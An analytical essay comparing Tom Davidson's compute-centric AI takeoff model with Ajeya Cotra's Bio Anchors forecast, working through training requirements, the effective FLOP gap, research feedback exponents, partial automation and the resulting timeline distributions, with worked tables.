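- Human labour and capital in hardware research, which had been growing at about 4% a year, start growing at about 17%. Davidson based this on past growth in research spending, including American defence and space research after the Second World War.
- Human labour in software research speeds up from about 20% to 25% a year. If cumulative research grows at 25%, software improves by 31% a year and doubles in efficiency every 2.2 years.
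- World spending on computation for AI doubles about every three years. Here the precedents are recent growth in chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.
- The largest training run takes a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips, until it uses about a tenth of them.

The last of these can grow very fast because a developer can use existing chips for one huge run instead of many small ones, without anyone having to build anything. Davidson thought this share could rise by three or four OOMs from its level when he was writing, but by only one or two by 2030. Open Philanthropy's text describes the rise as about threefold a year, but gives the growth rate as 72%, which is only a doubling.

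The doubling fits Davidson's totals better. Without any automation, he expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising, and by about 0.4 once the share stops rising.

Each kind of spending also has a ceiling. Hardware research can take no more than 1% of world output, and spending on the largest training run levels off at about the same share. Software and FLOP per dollar have upper limits too, and returns to research fall as technology approaches those limits. Cotra's Bio Anchors also assumed limits, but its spending on the largest run grows by only 3% a year once it hits the cap, whereas Davidson lets that spending keep doubling every three years after the run has taken its share of the chips.

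AI also affects spending through the size of the economy. If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster.

Even so, Davidson thought his forecast for hardware research felt "a little slow", because annual spending might more than double in one jump. But he doubted that the field could use so much new money well. The number of experienced chip designers can't grow as quickly as a budget.

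### How much partial automation adds

Suppose AI automates a share x of the tasks in the economy, or in a field of research. Output then rises by a factor between two limits:

minimum = 1/(1−x)

maximum = 1/(1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The minimum again assumes that AI only keeps pace with people. The maximum assumes unlimited AI on the automated tasks, so the human tasks become the bottleneck.

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage of another. It is negative when tasks depend on each other, and more negative values mean a tighter bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

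| Share AI automates | Minimum increase | Maximum increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The limits come from a standard economic formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. It combines the amounts done on each task into a single output:

output = (average of [amount done on each task]^ρ)^(1/ρ)

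When ρ is −0.5, this means taking 1/√(amount) for every task, averaging the results, squaring the average and dividing 1 by that square. If we start with one unit done on each task, output is 1.

If AI takes over half the tasks, the workers move to the other half and do two units on each. If AI also does two units on each of its own tasks, output is 2, the minimum. If AI does an unlimited amount, its tasks add nothing to the average, which falls to 0.5/√2, or 0.354. Output is then 1/0.354², or 8.

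Most of the gain in output comes well before AI becomes unlimited. Output rises to 4.6 when AI does ten times as much per task as the workers do on theirs, and to 6.6 when it does a hundred times as much. After that, more AI adds little until it can take over another task.

The maximum increase in output depends heavily on ρ, and Davidson calls the evidence behind his value only weakly relevant. At ρ = −1, automating half the tasks could raise output at most fourfold.

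The same equation applies to research, with "research done per year" in place of economic output. The contributions of people and AI multiply, so if human investment doubles the input to hardware research and AI doubles it again, the total quadruples. After wake-up, much more computing power goes to AI that does research, and software research can use up to about a fifth of the world's AI computation.

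#### Capital and experiments

In the model as described so far, full automation would let output grow without limit as long as someone could run more AI. Davidson prevents this by setting aside a fixed share of tasks that only capital can do. As the *Takeoff speeds report* points out, building a house takes physical materials and equipment that no amount of thinking can replace. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might therefore raise economic output by much less than a factor of two.

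Open Philanthropy's summary gives Davidson's guesses about how strong this limit is. If unlimited AI did every cognitive task but there were no extra capital, economic output would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. Davidson calls this a wild guess, and the longer report gives a fourfold rise in economic output. The limit isn't permanent, because a more productive economy can build more machines. But AI in this model speeds up chip research far more than housebuilding, at least at first.

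Software research needs little equipment besides computers, so its limiting factor is computation for experiments. A team of a million AI researchers would still have to test which of its ideas work, which may require large training runs. If experiments are the constraint, software progress is limited by growth in hardware and spending.

Even with all these limits, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast in Davidson's simulations, shortening the best-guess case from about 12 years to five. A toy calculation gives the same ratio. Suppose progress speeds up by the minimum, 1/(1−x), as x, AI's share of tasks, rises from 20% to 100%. At a constant speed of 1, this rise would take 0.8 units of time. With the speed-up it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32, because progress is much faster near the end than at the start.

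### The effective FLOP gap

The schedule of tasks depends on two numbers, the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%. Open Philanthropy's best guess for the gap is four OOMs, with anything from one to eight plausible. Davidson considers the gap the second most important input to takeoff speed, after the training requirement, but the evidence for its size is weak.

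Some of the evidence only sets an upper limit on the gap. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP and the largest training run in 2022 used 3 × 10^24, the gap is at most about 11.5 OOMs. Davidson also judged that AI trained with 10^27 effective FLOP could still do less than 20% of cognitive work, which lowers the limit to nine OOMs.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gets a similar answer from AI's economic value. According to estimates at the time, this value was doubling every two years, while the compute used in training runs grew by about one OOM over the same period. If AI in 2022 could automate at most 1% of tasks, reaching 20% would take more than four doublings, and so at least 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That leaves a gap of no more than 7.5 OOMs.

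Experience with language models suggests a gap of about five OOMs. OpenAI used roughly 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might separate 20% automation from full automation, and 300 × 300 is about five OOMs. He also noted that language models seemed likely to master some tests about four OOMs before others. Real jobs vary more than language tests do, so the gap for the whole economy ought to be wider than four OOMs.

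Data on human brains suggest a much narrower gap. Studies associate a 10% larger brain with about five extra IQ points. What Davidson calls a heroic extrapolation implies that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training computation, so the gap would be about two OOMs. If training computation only has to grow in proportion to size, as it does over a human lifetime, the gap would be about one OOM.

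This argument's weakness is that it puts all ability on a single scale. AI can be far better than people at recalling facts and far worse at running a long project, so it could automate many tasks well before it matched people on the rest.

The gap may be small, because it is often hard to automate part of a job without redesigning the whole job, so a system that can usefully do 20% of work may already be close to doing all of it. But if the easy tasks need only ten seconds of work per training example and the hard ones need a month, the difference in horizon length alone makes the gap more than five OOMs.

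Four OOMs is a reasonable compromise between these arguments, but they are guesses, and none of them measures how much more computation it takes to automate the last 80% of work.

#### Why a wider gap brings full automation earlier

A wider gap makes takeoff slower, since there is further to go from 20% to 100% automation. If the training requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap also makes full automation arrive sooner. It lowers the training requirement for 20% automation, so AI starts to help with research earlier and investors start to spend more on AI earlier.

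The next table fixes the requirement at 10^36 FLOP and starts from 10^26. For simplicity, it assumes that effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can perform 20% of tasks, and by one OOM a year after that.

| Effective FLOP gap | Wake-up at (FLOP) | 20% of tasks at (FLOP) | Years until 20% | Length of takeoff | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 10^33.3 | 10^34 | 16 | 2 years | 18 |
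| 4 OOMs | 10^30.7 | 10^32 | 12 | 4 years | 16 |
| 7 OOMs | 10^26.7 | 10^29 | 6 | 7 years | 13 |

Widening the gap by one order of magnitude shortens the slow early stage by two years and lengthens the takeoff by one year. In the full model, the growth rate changes gradually and wake-up comes before the 20% level, but the trade-off occurs for the same reason.

Given this trade-off, Davidson concluded that long timelines, with no full automation by 2060, probably depend on both a high training requirement and a narrow gap. A high requirement alone may not be enough, because AI that falls well short of it could still speed up research or bring in trillions of dollars. Davidson allowed for exceptions if returns to research are too poor to reach even the lower level in time, or if AI turns out to be useful across the economy but not in AI research.

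A slower takeoff means an earlier arrival only when the gap changes and everything else stays the same. If takeoff is slow because human tasks or experiments hold research back more than expected, AI helps less at every stage and full automation comes later.

The fixed spacing of the schedule also causes an odd result. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but keeps 20% automation at 10^32. The gap widens to seven OOMs, and the model spreads out the easiest tasks as well, which lowers their requirements. Wake-up then takes only about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure, so the investment boom comes sooner. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks is not a good reason to lower it for the easiest ones. Anyone who changes the gap should check the requirements below 20% automation before trusting the resulting date.

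### Trading training for thinking time

Unlike Bio Anchors, Davidson's model also allows for early automation through letting an AI work for longer. Developers can often get better answers this way, for instance by generating many solutions and choosing the best. Open Philanthropy's summary cites an OpenAI result that choosing the best of 100 attempts at mathematics problems helped as much as making the AI 30 times as large.

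If this works for most tasks, a developer could train a system with a tenth of the required computation and make up the difference with 100 times the thinking time. The trade is feasible because the same chips could run an enormous number of AIs. Suppose a developer has enough computing power to run 100 billion full-strength AIs, but trains a system with 10^34 FLOP instead of 10^36. Running the weaker system with that computing power might match the output of a billion full-strength AIs. That would still be far more researchers than the tens of thousands of people who worked on leading AI software when Davidson was writing.

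Davidson thought this could cut the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. In his best-guess case, it brings the date forward by about five years. So the model's earlier dates come partly from assuming that a given training run can do more, as well as from AI speeding up its own development.

### What remains assumed

Companies in the model don't weigh the cost of a training run against the profit they expect. Spending follows one set of rules before wake-up and another after it, which Davidson describes as "hacky". A developer that can't capture much of the value it creates might spend much less than these rules predict, and frightened governments might spend more. Epoch AI's later model, GATE, lets investment respond to expected returns and makes it costly to expand computing power and other capital too quickly.

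The model leaves out data too. It treats better software and more computation as the only inputs to a more capable AI, but training also takes text, examples of skilled work and environments in which an AI can practise. Investment and automation might increase these as well, but high-quality data, unlike the other inputs, weren't doubling every one to three years. Davidson thought including data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly people could produce more.

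The model includes a delay between hardware research and the resulting chips, but none between developing an AI and putting it to work. It counts the gain as soon as AI can readily automate a task and there is enough computing power, even though the definition of "readily" allows organisations up to a year to make the changes. The model also assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. Both simplifications make full automation come too early.

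How much too early the model's forecasts are depends on which industries adopt AI slowly. Hospitals and law firms may take many years, but that hardly slows the feedback if AI companies and chipmakers adopt it at once. Davidson expected those two industries to be quick because they face fewer regulations and don't need to win over a wary public. If he is right, the model's forecasts of economic growth are much less reliable than its forecasts of AI ability.

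The model also assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. Davidson gave about a 6% probability to a large jump around the human level, in which more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace would happen at once. The model's list of tasks is fixed too, although a changing economy will keep creating new kinds of work. If AI is bad at the new tasks, people could still have plenty to do even after it automates everything they did in 2020.

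## Why feedback can narrow or widen a forecast

Davidson's model has so many inputs that it is hard to see which of them makes its forecasts wide. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it puts all the feedback into one parameter:

growth rate of A = g₀ × (A/A₀)^ε

A is effective compute, A₀ is its starting value and g₀ is its starting growth rate. The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how the growth rate changes as A rises. If ε is zero, the growth rate stays constant, which is plain extrapolation. If ε is 0.2, every tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.6 (10^0.2), and if ε is −0.2, it divides the growth rate by the same factor.

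The growth rate is (dA/dt)/A, so the time needed for a small gain dA is dA divided by A times the growth rate. Adding up these times from A₀ to the requirement A₁ gives the wait:

T = [1 − (A₁/A₀)^(−ε)] / (ε × g₀)

When ε is zero, this becomes T = ln(A₁/A₀)/g₀. The table uses g₀ = 0.5 per year, which is a 65% annual rise, or 0.22 OOMs per year.

| Distance to the requirement | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0 | ε = −0.2 |
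|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 18 years | 53 years |
| 8 OOMs | 10 years | 37 years | 388 years |
| Difference | 1.3 years | 18 years | 335 years |

Real effective compute has been growing about four times as fast as this. A higher g₀ shortens every wait by the same factor, so the waits would be about a quarter as long and the ratios between them would not change.

### Known acceleration makes the requirement matter less

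With plain extrapolation, each OOM takes 4.6 years. When ε is 0.2, the first OOM takes 3.7 years and each later one takes 37% less time than the one before, so the next three take 2.3, 1.5 and 0.9 years. The fifth to eighth OOMs together take only 1.3 years, so a forecaster who is sure of this acceleration can be wrong about the requirement by a factor of 10,000 and still get the date almost right.

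The delay from a slightly higher requirement depends on how fast A is growing when it reaches the requirement, not on its current growth rate. Each extra OOM takes about 2.3 years divided by the growth rate at that point. Feedback that speeds up growth therefore narrows the forecast, and growth that slows down widens it. For example, when ε is −0.2, growth slows so much that the eighth OOM alone takes 147 years.

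Nearly all the width of the published Bio Anchors forecast comes from uncertainty about the requirement, so someone who accepted Cotra's whole range of requirements but was certain of strong acceleration would get a much narrower forecast than hers.

### Uncertainty about the feedback stretches the late side

Now suppose the requirement is known to be four OOMs away, but ε is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25. The 10th percentile of the arrival date is 8 years away, at an ε of 0.2, and the 90th is 53 years away, at an ε of −0.2. The median is 18 years, the same as for the plain trend, so the interval extends 10 years before the median and 35 years after it.

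The symmetrical uncertainty about ε produces a lopsided range of dates, with a cluster of early dates from positive values and a long right tail from negative ones. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the wait by less than four years, whereas lowering it from −0.1 to −0.2 adds 23 years. The first change is small because the wait is already short and can't fall below zero.

If the requirement is known, the chance that AI arrives later than the trend predicts equals the chance that ε is negative. A forecaster who gives negative ε a 30% probability should also give a 30% probability to dates later than the trend predicts, however strong the feedback is in the other 70% of cases.

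The next table adds uncertainty about the requirement, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.5 OOMs away, so its 10th and 90th percentiles are 4 and 8 OOMs.

| Assumption about ε | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 37 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 (plain trend) | 18 years | 28 years | 37 years | 10% |
| Exactly 0.2 | 8 years | 9 years | 10 years | 0% |
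| Anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 | 7 years | 9 years | 13 years | 0% |
| Anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25 | 9 years | 25 years | 157 years | 39% |
| Anywhere from −0.15 to 0.35 | 6 years | 14 years | 58 years | 19% |

Uncertainty about feedback doesn't have to make a forecast wide. In the third row, ε can vary threefold, yet the interval is only about six years long, a third as long as the plain trend's. The interval becomes very long only when the range of ε includes negative values.

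The last row is the most relevant to whether extrapolation puts too much probability on long timelines. Its median wait is half the plain trend's, but it gives nearly twice as much probability to a wait of more than 37 years. If that row's model is right, the plain trend's median is far too late, and the trend also puts too little probability on such long waits.

### Where the exponent comes from

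The value of ε depends on how hard research is and who does it. The usual starting point is the semi-endogenous growth model, written here for software efficiency alone:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and β is the exponent called φ in GATE's version. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of θ × L^λ × A^(−β).

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. (This assumes that better algorithms make AI cheaper to run as well as to train.) Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which means that

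ε = λ − β

Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. If r is 1.25, a 1% increase in research input eventually makes software 1.25% more efficient. That provides 1.25% more AI researchers, so the next round of improvement is slightly larger. If r is 0.8, each round is smaller than the last.

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but the size of ε also depends on λ, because ε = λ × (1 − 1/r). Davidson estimated r at 1.25 for software. If λ is 1, ε is 0.2. If duplicated research lowers λ to 0.7 and r stays at 1.25, ε falls to 0.14, and covering four orders of magnitude takes ten years instead of eight.

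The evidence is consistent with either a positive or a negative ε. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted this equation to a chess engine, and their estimates imply an ε of about −0.08. In three of four other software fields, their 90% interval for r includes values above and below 1. A forecaster who relies on such estimates should therefore expect results like those in the last two rows of the table, at least for the software part of the feedback.

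#### The same test with more inputs

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the test in a form that also works when AI does only part of the research. They ask how much dA/dt rises when A rises by 1% and human labour and chips stay fixed. If it rises by more than 1%, growth is accelerating on its own. In the notation above, dA/dt rises by (1 + ε)%, so the condition is again ε > 0.

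They call an ε of exactly zero a knife-edge. Since there is no particular reason for λ and β to be equal, a steady trend in software usually needs another explanation. The most likely one is that ideas have been getting harder to find while companies have been hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

Feedback through the economy makes acceleration easier. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy where AI can replace human workers and where investment can therefore increase every input. Output is technology multiplied by capital to the power α, and capital here includes the computers that run AI. When output rises by 1%, investors can build 1% more capital, which raises output by α%. The extra research eventually raises technology by r%, and output with it. Growth therefore accelerates when

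r + α > 1

The argument that two identical factories produce twice as much as one suggests an α of 1, in which case any positive r passes this test. Erdil and Besiroglu note that even an r of 0.32, a standard estimate for the whole American economy, requires an α of only 0.68. An economy can therefore pass even if software research on a fixed number of chips would slow down. But the feedback through the economy may take much longer, because factories and power plants have to be built.

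### Davidson's calculation with a shrinking list of tasks

Open Philanthropy published a toy calculation in a footnote that handles feedback differently and matches Davidson's simulated speed-up of takeoff. The speed of progress is always 1 without feedback and 1/x with it, where x is now the share of the journey to full automation that remains.

When the remaining distance is x, covering a small distance dx takes x × dx units of time. Over the last share f of the journey, these times add up to f²/2, compared with f without feedback, so feedback makes that part 2/f times as fast.

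| Part of the journey | Time without feedback | Time with feedback | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 times |
| Last 80% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.5 times |
| Last 20% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 times |
| Whole journey | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 times |

The second row corresponds to takeoff. Davidson called its similarity to his full simulations striking, but the toy model leaves out so much that the agreement is weak evidence that either calculation is right.

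Feedback narrows a forecast much less in Davidson's toy model than in the model with ε. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether four or eight OOMs of progress are needed, and growth without feedback is again 0.5 a year. In Davidson's model, feedback cuts the two waits from 18 and 37 years to 9 and 18. The waits still differ by about nine years, compared with 1.3 years in the other model when ε is 0.2. This is because progress in Davidson's model speeds up according to the *share* of the needed OOMs gained, so an AI developer who has gained four OOMs out of eight gets only the speed-up of one who has gained two out of four. In the model with ε, four OOMs bring the same speed-up however many are needed in total.

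The toy model also overstates the benefit of automation when the effective FLOP gap is wide, because it ignores that a boost to research fades as the easier improvements run out. Davidson acknowledges that the overstatement could be significant, and his full model corrects for it. When the gap is narrow, takeoff ends before the fading matters much.

### Partial automation

The formula with ε has the opposite fault: it applies full feedback from the first day. In practice, AI does a little of the research at first and takes over more as it improves. If a 1% rise in software efficiency raises total research effort by only s%, the exponent becomes

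ε = λ × s − β

and growth accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. With an r of 1.25, s must be above 0.8. If s is 0.3 and λ is 1, ε is −0.5, so progress would soon slow down without more people or chips, even though AI is helping. In the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, AI's help falls short of the threshold but is getting stronger.

If the feedback starts late, it also can't narrow a forecast as much. Suppose growth stays at 0.5 a year until AI can automate research, and ε is 0.2 from then on.

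| When AI can automate research | Wait if 4 OOMs are needed | Wait if 8 OOMs are needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 8 years | 10 years | 1.3 years |
| After 2 OOMs, in both cases | 15 years | 19 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 OOMs before the requirement, in both cases | 15 years | 34 years | 18 years |

In the last row, feedback brings both dates forward by about three years but leaves the forecast as wide as one from a plain trend. Acceleration can reduce only the uncertainty about the distance left once it begins, not the uncertainty about when AI will become good enough to automate research. To justify a narrow forecast, a modeller needs evidence about both when the feedback will start and how strong it will be.

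### Ceilings and temporary acceleration

When ε is positive, the formula makes A infinite after 1/(ε × g₀) years, which is ten years when ε is 0.2. Its growth rates become impossible before that. After eight OOMs, effective compute would double every 13 days, although a single large training run can take months. Davidson's toy model has the same problem, because 1/x becomes infinite as the last task disappears.

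A speed limit weakens the narrowing effect without removing it. If A can grow by at most one OOM a year, an ε of 0.2 gives waits of 8.5 and 12.5 years for the two requirements. This four-year gap is still much smaller than the 18-year gap under the plain trend.

Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms used to build it. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, training would be only twice as efficient. Some algorithms are also near their limits. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance.

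A temporary spurt can widen a forecast in both directions. Suppose ε is 0.2 for the first two OOMs and −0.2 after that. Meeting a requirement of four OOMs then takes 12 years, six fewer than with a plain trend, while meeting a requirement of eight OOMs takes 65 years, 28 more. Someone who extrapolated the rapid acceleration of the first six years would badly underestimate the time needed for eight OOMs.

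### Human effort that keeps growing

The very late dates in the first table, such as 388 years, depend on human effort staying constant for centuries. If people keep adding to the research, growth doesn't fade away even when ε is negative. With human effort growing at a rate n, the growth rate of A eventually settles at

λ × n / |ε|

The next table keeps ε at −0.2 and λ at 1.

| Growth in human research effort | Wait for 4 OOMs | Wait for 8 OOMs |
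|---|---|---|
| None | 53 years | 388 years |
| 3% a year | 32 years | 85 years |
| 10% a year | 18 years | 37 years |

The bottom row is identical to the plain trend because human effort growing at 10% a year exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of research, which keeps growth at 0.5 a year. A steady trend can therefore continue for decades even though feedback from AI is too weak to sustain it.

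Companies can't expand their research staff by 10% a year forever, because they eventually run out of people to hire. In the long run, human effort grows only about as fast as the population. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect that, without AI workers, sustained economic growth will be no faster than the highest rates of population growth, around 3% a year, which is consistent with the historical record. The world's population is growing more slowly than that, so even the middle row may be too optimistic for an 85-year wait.

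Davidson's toy model also leaves out growth in human effort, but his full model includes it. While human investment in hardware research grows at 17% a year after "wake-up", a negative ε would delay full automation only a little. The right tail of such a forecast depends more on what happens if investment reaches its limit before AI can do most of the research.

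## Bio Anchors and Davidson's model compared

Davidson put the same training requirements into both models and compared the dates. Full automation came earlier in his model than transformative AI did in Bio Anchors, even though full automation is the harder milestone. The gap was largest when the training requirement was highest, which supports the suspicion that extrapolation puts too much probability on late dates. But the two models also differ in ways other than feedback from AI.

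### Dates for the same requirement

Open Philanthropy published dates for a low, a middling and a high requirement.

| Requirement for full automation (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Transformative AI in Bio Anchors | Full automation in Davidson's model | Years between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

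The published figures for 10^39 FLOP contain a mistake. Open Philanthropy gives the difference between the two models as eight years, but the printed dates, 2050 and 2062, are 12 years apart. If the printed dates are right, raising the requirement from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP delays arrival by 19 years in Bio Anchors and by 12 in Davidson's model. If the eight-year difference is right and one of the dates is wrong, the delays are either 19 and 16 years or 15 and 12. The delay is shorter in Davidson's model in every case, by seven years if the printed dates are right and by three if the eight-year difference is right.

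Going by the published dates, each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement adds two years in Davidson's model, whether the requirement is low or high. In Bio Anchors, it adds 2.3 years up to 10^36 FLOP and four years beyond that, largely because spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s and hardly grows afterwards. The two models' dates therefore differ most when the requirement is high.

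Davidson assumed that transformative AI needs a tenth of the computation that full automation does, so the Bio Anchors date beside 10^36 FLOP is the date for 10^35. If both columns used the same milestone, the difference would grow by about two years, the time an extra order of magnitude takes in his model.

The changing gap, on the other hand, makes feedback look more powerful than it is. With the gaps in the table, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10^30, 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP, so raising the final requirement by six OOMs raises the requirement for economically useful AI by only three. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year before the 20% level and by one OOM a year after it, as in the earlier example, keeping the gap at four OOMs would make the 10^33 date a year earlier and the 10^39 date two years later. The 12-year span would become 15 years.

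The effect could be larger in the full model. In a forum post about his draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson writes that shortening takeoff by two years while holding the requirement fixed delays full automation by three years. So part of the narrowing comes from assuming that AI with very high requirements has useful predecessors. How much those predecessors speed up progress is a separate question.

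### What brings the dates forward

Davidson's model reaches 10^36 FLOP six years earlier than Bio Anchors. Open Philanthropy estimates that AI's own contribution, through research and economic growth, makes the date about six years earlier. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run makes it about two years earlier still. The gap is six years rather than eight presumably because Davidson's model also includes some delays that Bio Anchors lacks.

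Only part of the two years from spending is due to feedback. Investors "wake up" when AI becomes impressive enough, so AI's progress determines when spending accelerates. But the growth rates after that point are guesses about human behaviour, and a forecaster could use similar rates in an extrapolation.

In the simulations, most of AI's contribution comes very late. The table shows the median doubling time across simulations for three quantities as full automation approaches.

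| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Software efficiency doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

The figures for world output are too high, as Davidson acknowledges, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. The research figures are more informative. Ten years before full automation, hardware is improving more slowly than in Bio Anchors, where FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Even five years before full automation, a trend line would still predict the progress in both hardware and software.

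In the best-guess case, automation shortens takeoff from about 12 years to five. Those seven years are roughly the whole effect of feedback on the date, which fits the six-year estimate. Because the feedback comes so late, it does little to reduce uncertainty about when AI will reach the 20% level.

### Why long timelines may need two things to go wrong

If full automation needs an enormous training run, extrapolating a trend line puts it far in the future. Davidson expects weaker AI to speed up progress toward that requirement, so he thinks full automation after 2060 probably requires both a high training requirement and a narrow gap between weaker AI and full automation.

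In his forum post, Davidson turns this into a condition about 2040. The world can reach 2060 without full automation only if nobody has built, by 2040, an AI good enough for rising investment and automated research to complete the automation within about two decades. That AI could be far easier to build than one that can do every task. Davidson had once given more weight to the economists' worry that if AI automates 90% of tasks, the last 10% will limit progress. He came to think that automating 90% would speed up research and attract so much money that the other 10% would soon be automated too.

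As a hypothetical example, suppose an extrapolation gives a 40% chance that the requirement is too high to meet by 2060. If the gap is narrow in only 30% of those cases, the chance of a late date falls to 12%. The 30% could be too high, because Davidson thinks high requirements tend to come with wide gaps. The hardest tasks may need training with very long horizons, while many easier ones don't.

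Davidson's exceptions, such as poor returns to research or AI that is no use to AI researchers, would raise the 12% chance of a late date. He adds that research will slow down when its share of the economy stops rising, as it eventually must. If one of these prevented the speed-up in a quarter of the cases with a wide gap, the chance of a late date would rise by seven percentage points to 19%, which is still less than half of 40%.

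Full automation could also arrive late if AI automates the easy tasks and then stalls because good data for the hard ones takes years to collect, leading disappointed investors to cut their spending. This could happen even if the gap is wide and the computation is never out of reach. Davidson's model can't produce this outcome because it leaves out data and the possibility that investors lose interest. The rule that slower takeoff means earlier arrival can also fail within the model. Widening the gap to seven OOMs, tightening the bottleneck parameter ρ from −0.5 to −1.25, and removing the option of trading training for thinking time makes both takeoff slower and full automation later.

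The two conditions are therefore not a proof, but someone who expects a late date still has to explain why useful but limited AI won't help much, or won't exist. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which reruns Davidson's model on newer data, similarly concludes that the arguments for short timelines may be wrong, but that it is difficult to be confident in long ones.

### The two distributions

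A matched table shows results for three chosen requirements. For the whole forecast, Davidson ran his model 10,000 times, sampling the requirement from Cotra's distribution shifted up by one order of magnitude, along with his other inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this exercise and a second version with a lower range of requirements.

| | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model | Davidson's model, lower requirements |
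|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2031 | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| Median | 2052 | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th percentile | after 2100 | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th percentile | after 2100 | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| 10th percentile to median | 21 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 10th to 80th percentile | more than 69 years | 41 years | 17 years |
| Chance of arrival after 2100 | 22% | 11% | 1–10% |

Davidson's forecast is narrower than Cotra's on every interval that has a definite length. This is surprising because his model includes feedback, and some of its runs explode while others fizzle, which should spread out its dates. The model also has many parameters that could add to the spread. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts 16 main ones and 50 additional ones. Davidson himself makes no general claim about forecast width.

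The narrowing is mostly on the late side. Davidson's 10th percentile is only a year or two earlier than Cotra's, but his model reaches a 78% chance of arrival around 2070, compared with 2100 in Bio Anchors. The middle of the forecast also moves considerably earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 15%. Interpolating linearly between Davidson's 20th percentile, 2032.7, and his median gives about 29% for full automation by the same year.

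Davidson's changes brought the dates closer, but they barely changed the uncertainty about the early dates when it is measured as a ratio. Cotra's median wait, counted from 2020, is 2.9 times as long as her 10th percentile wait. Davidson's, counted from 2022, is 2.8 times as long as his.

Davidson's simulation also gives about a 31% chance that full automation comes after 2060, even though in his view it may be hard to avoid by then. This estimate uses a straight line between his median and 80th percentile. The same method gives about 45% for Bio Anchors.

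#### What else differs between the forecasts

Cotra gave a 10% probability that none of her anchors would be enough, and Davidson cut this to 4%. Making the same cut in Bio Anchors and scaling up the other weights lowers its probability of arrival after 2100 from 22% to about 17%. So nearly half of the 11-point fall in that probability between the two models comes from a changed opinion about extreme requirements rather than from feedback. If AI doesn't arrive this century in the cases where no anchor is enough, the probability of arrival after 2100 in the other cases falls from about 13% to 7%.

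The higher milestone has the opposite effect. It adds about two years to a typical date in Davidson's model, and without it the model's probability of long timelines would be even lower.

Davidson also correlated some of the model's inputs. Fast growth in software research investment tends to come with fast growth in hardware research investment, and low requirements tend to come with fast-growing investment. Both correlations widen the forecast, because some runs combine several favorable inputs and others combine several unfavorable ones. Correlating high requirements with wide gaps narrows it. Davidson suspected that he had made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes.

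Davidson's sampling method again excludes extreme values. For every input except the training requirement, half of the draws fall between a conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. If the best guess for a growth rate were 20% a year and the range ran from 10% to 40%, no run would use 5% or 60%. Davidson also redrew the inputs whenever a run implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs and removed some of the widest gaps, which would have produced very early dates.

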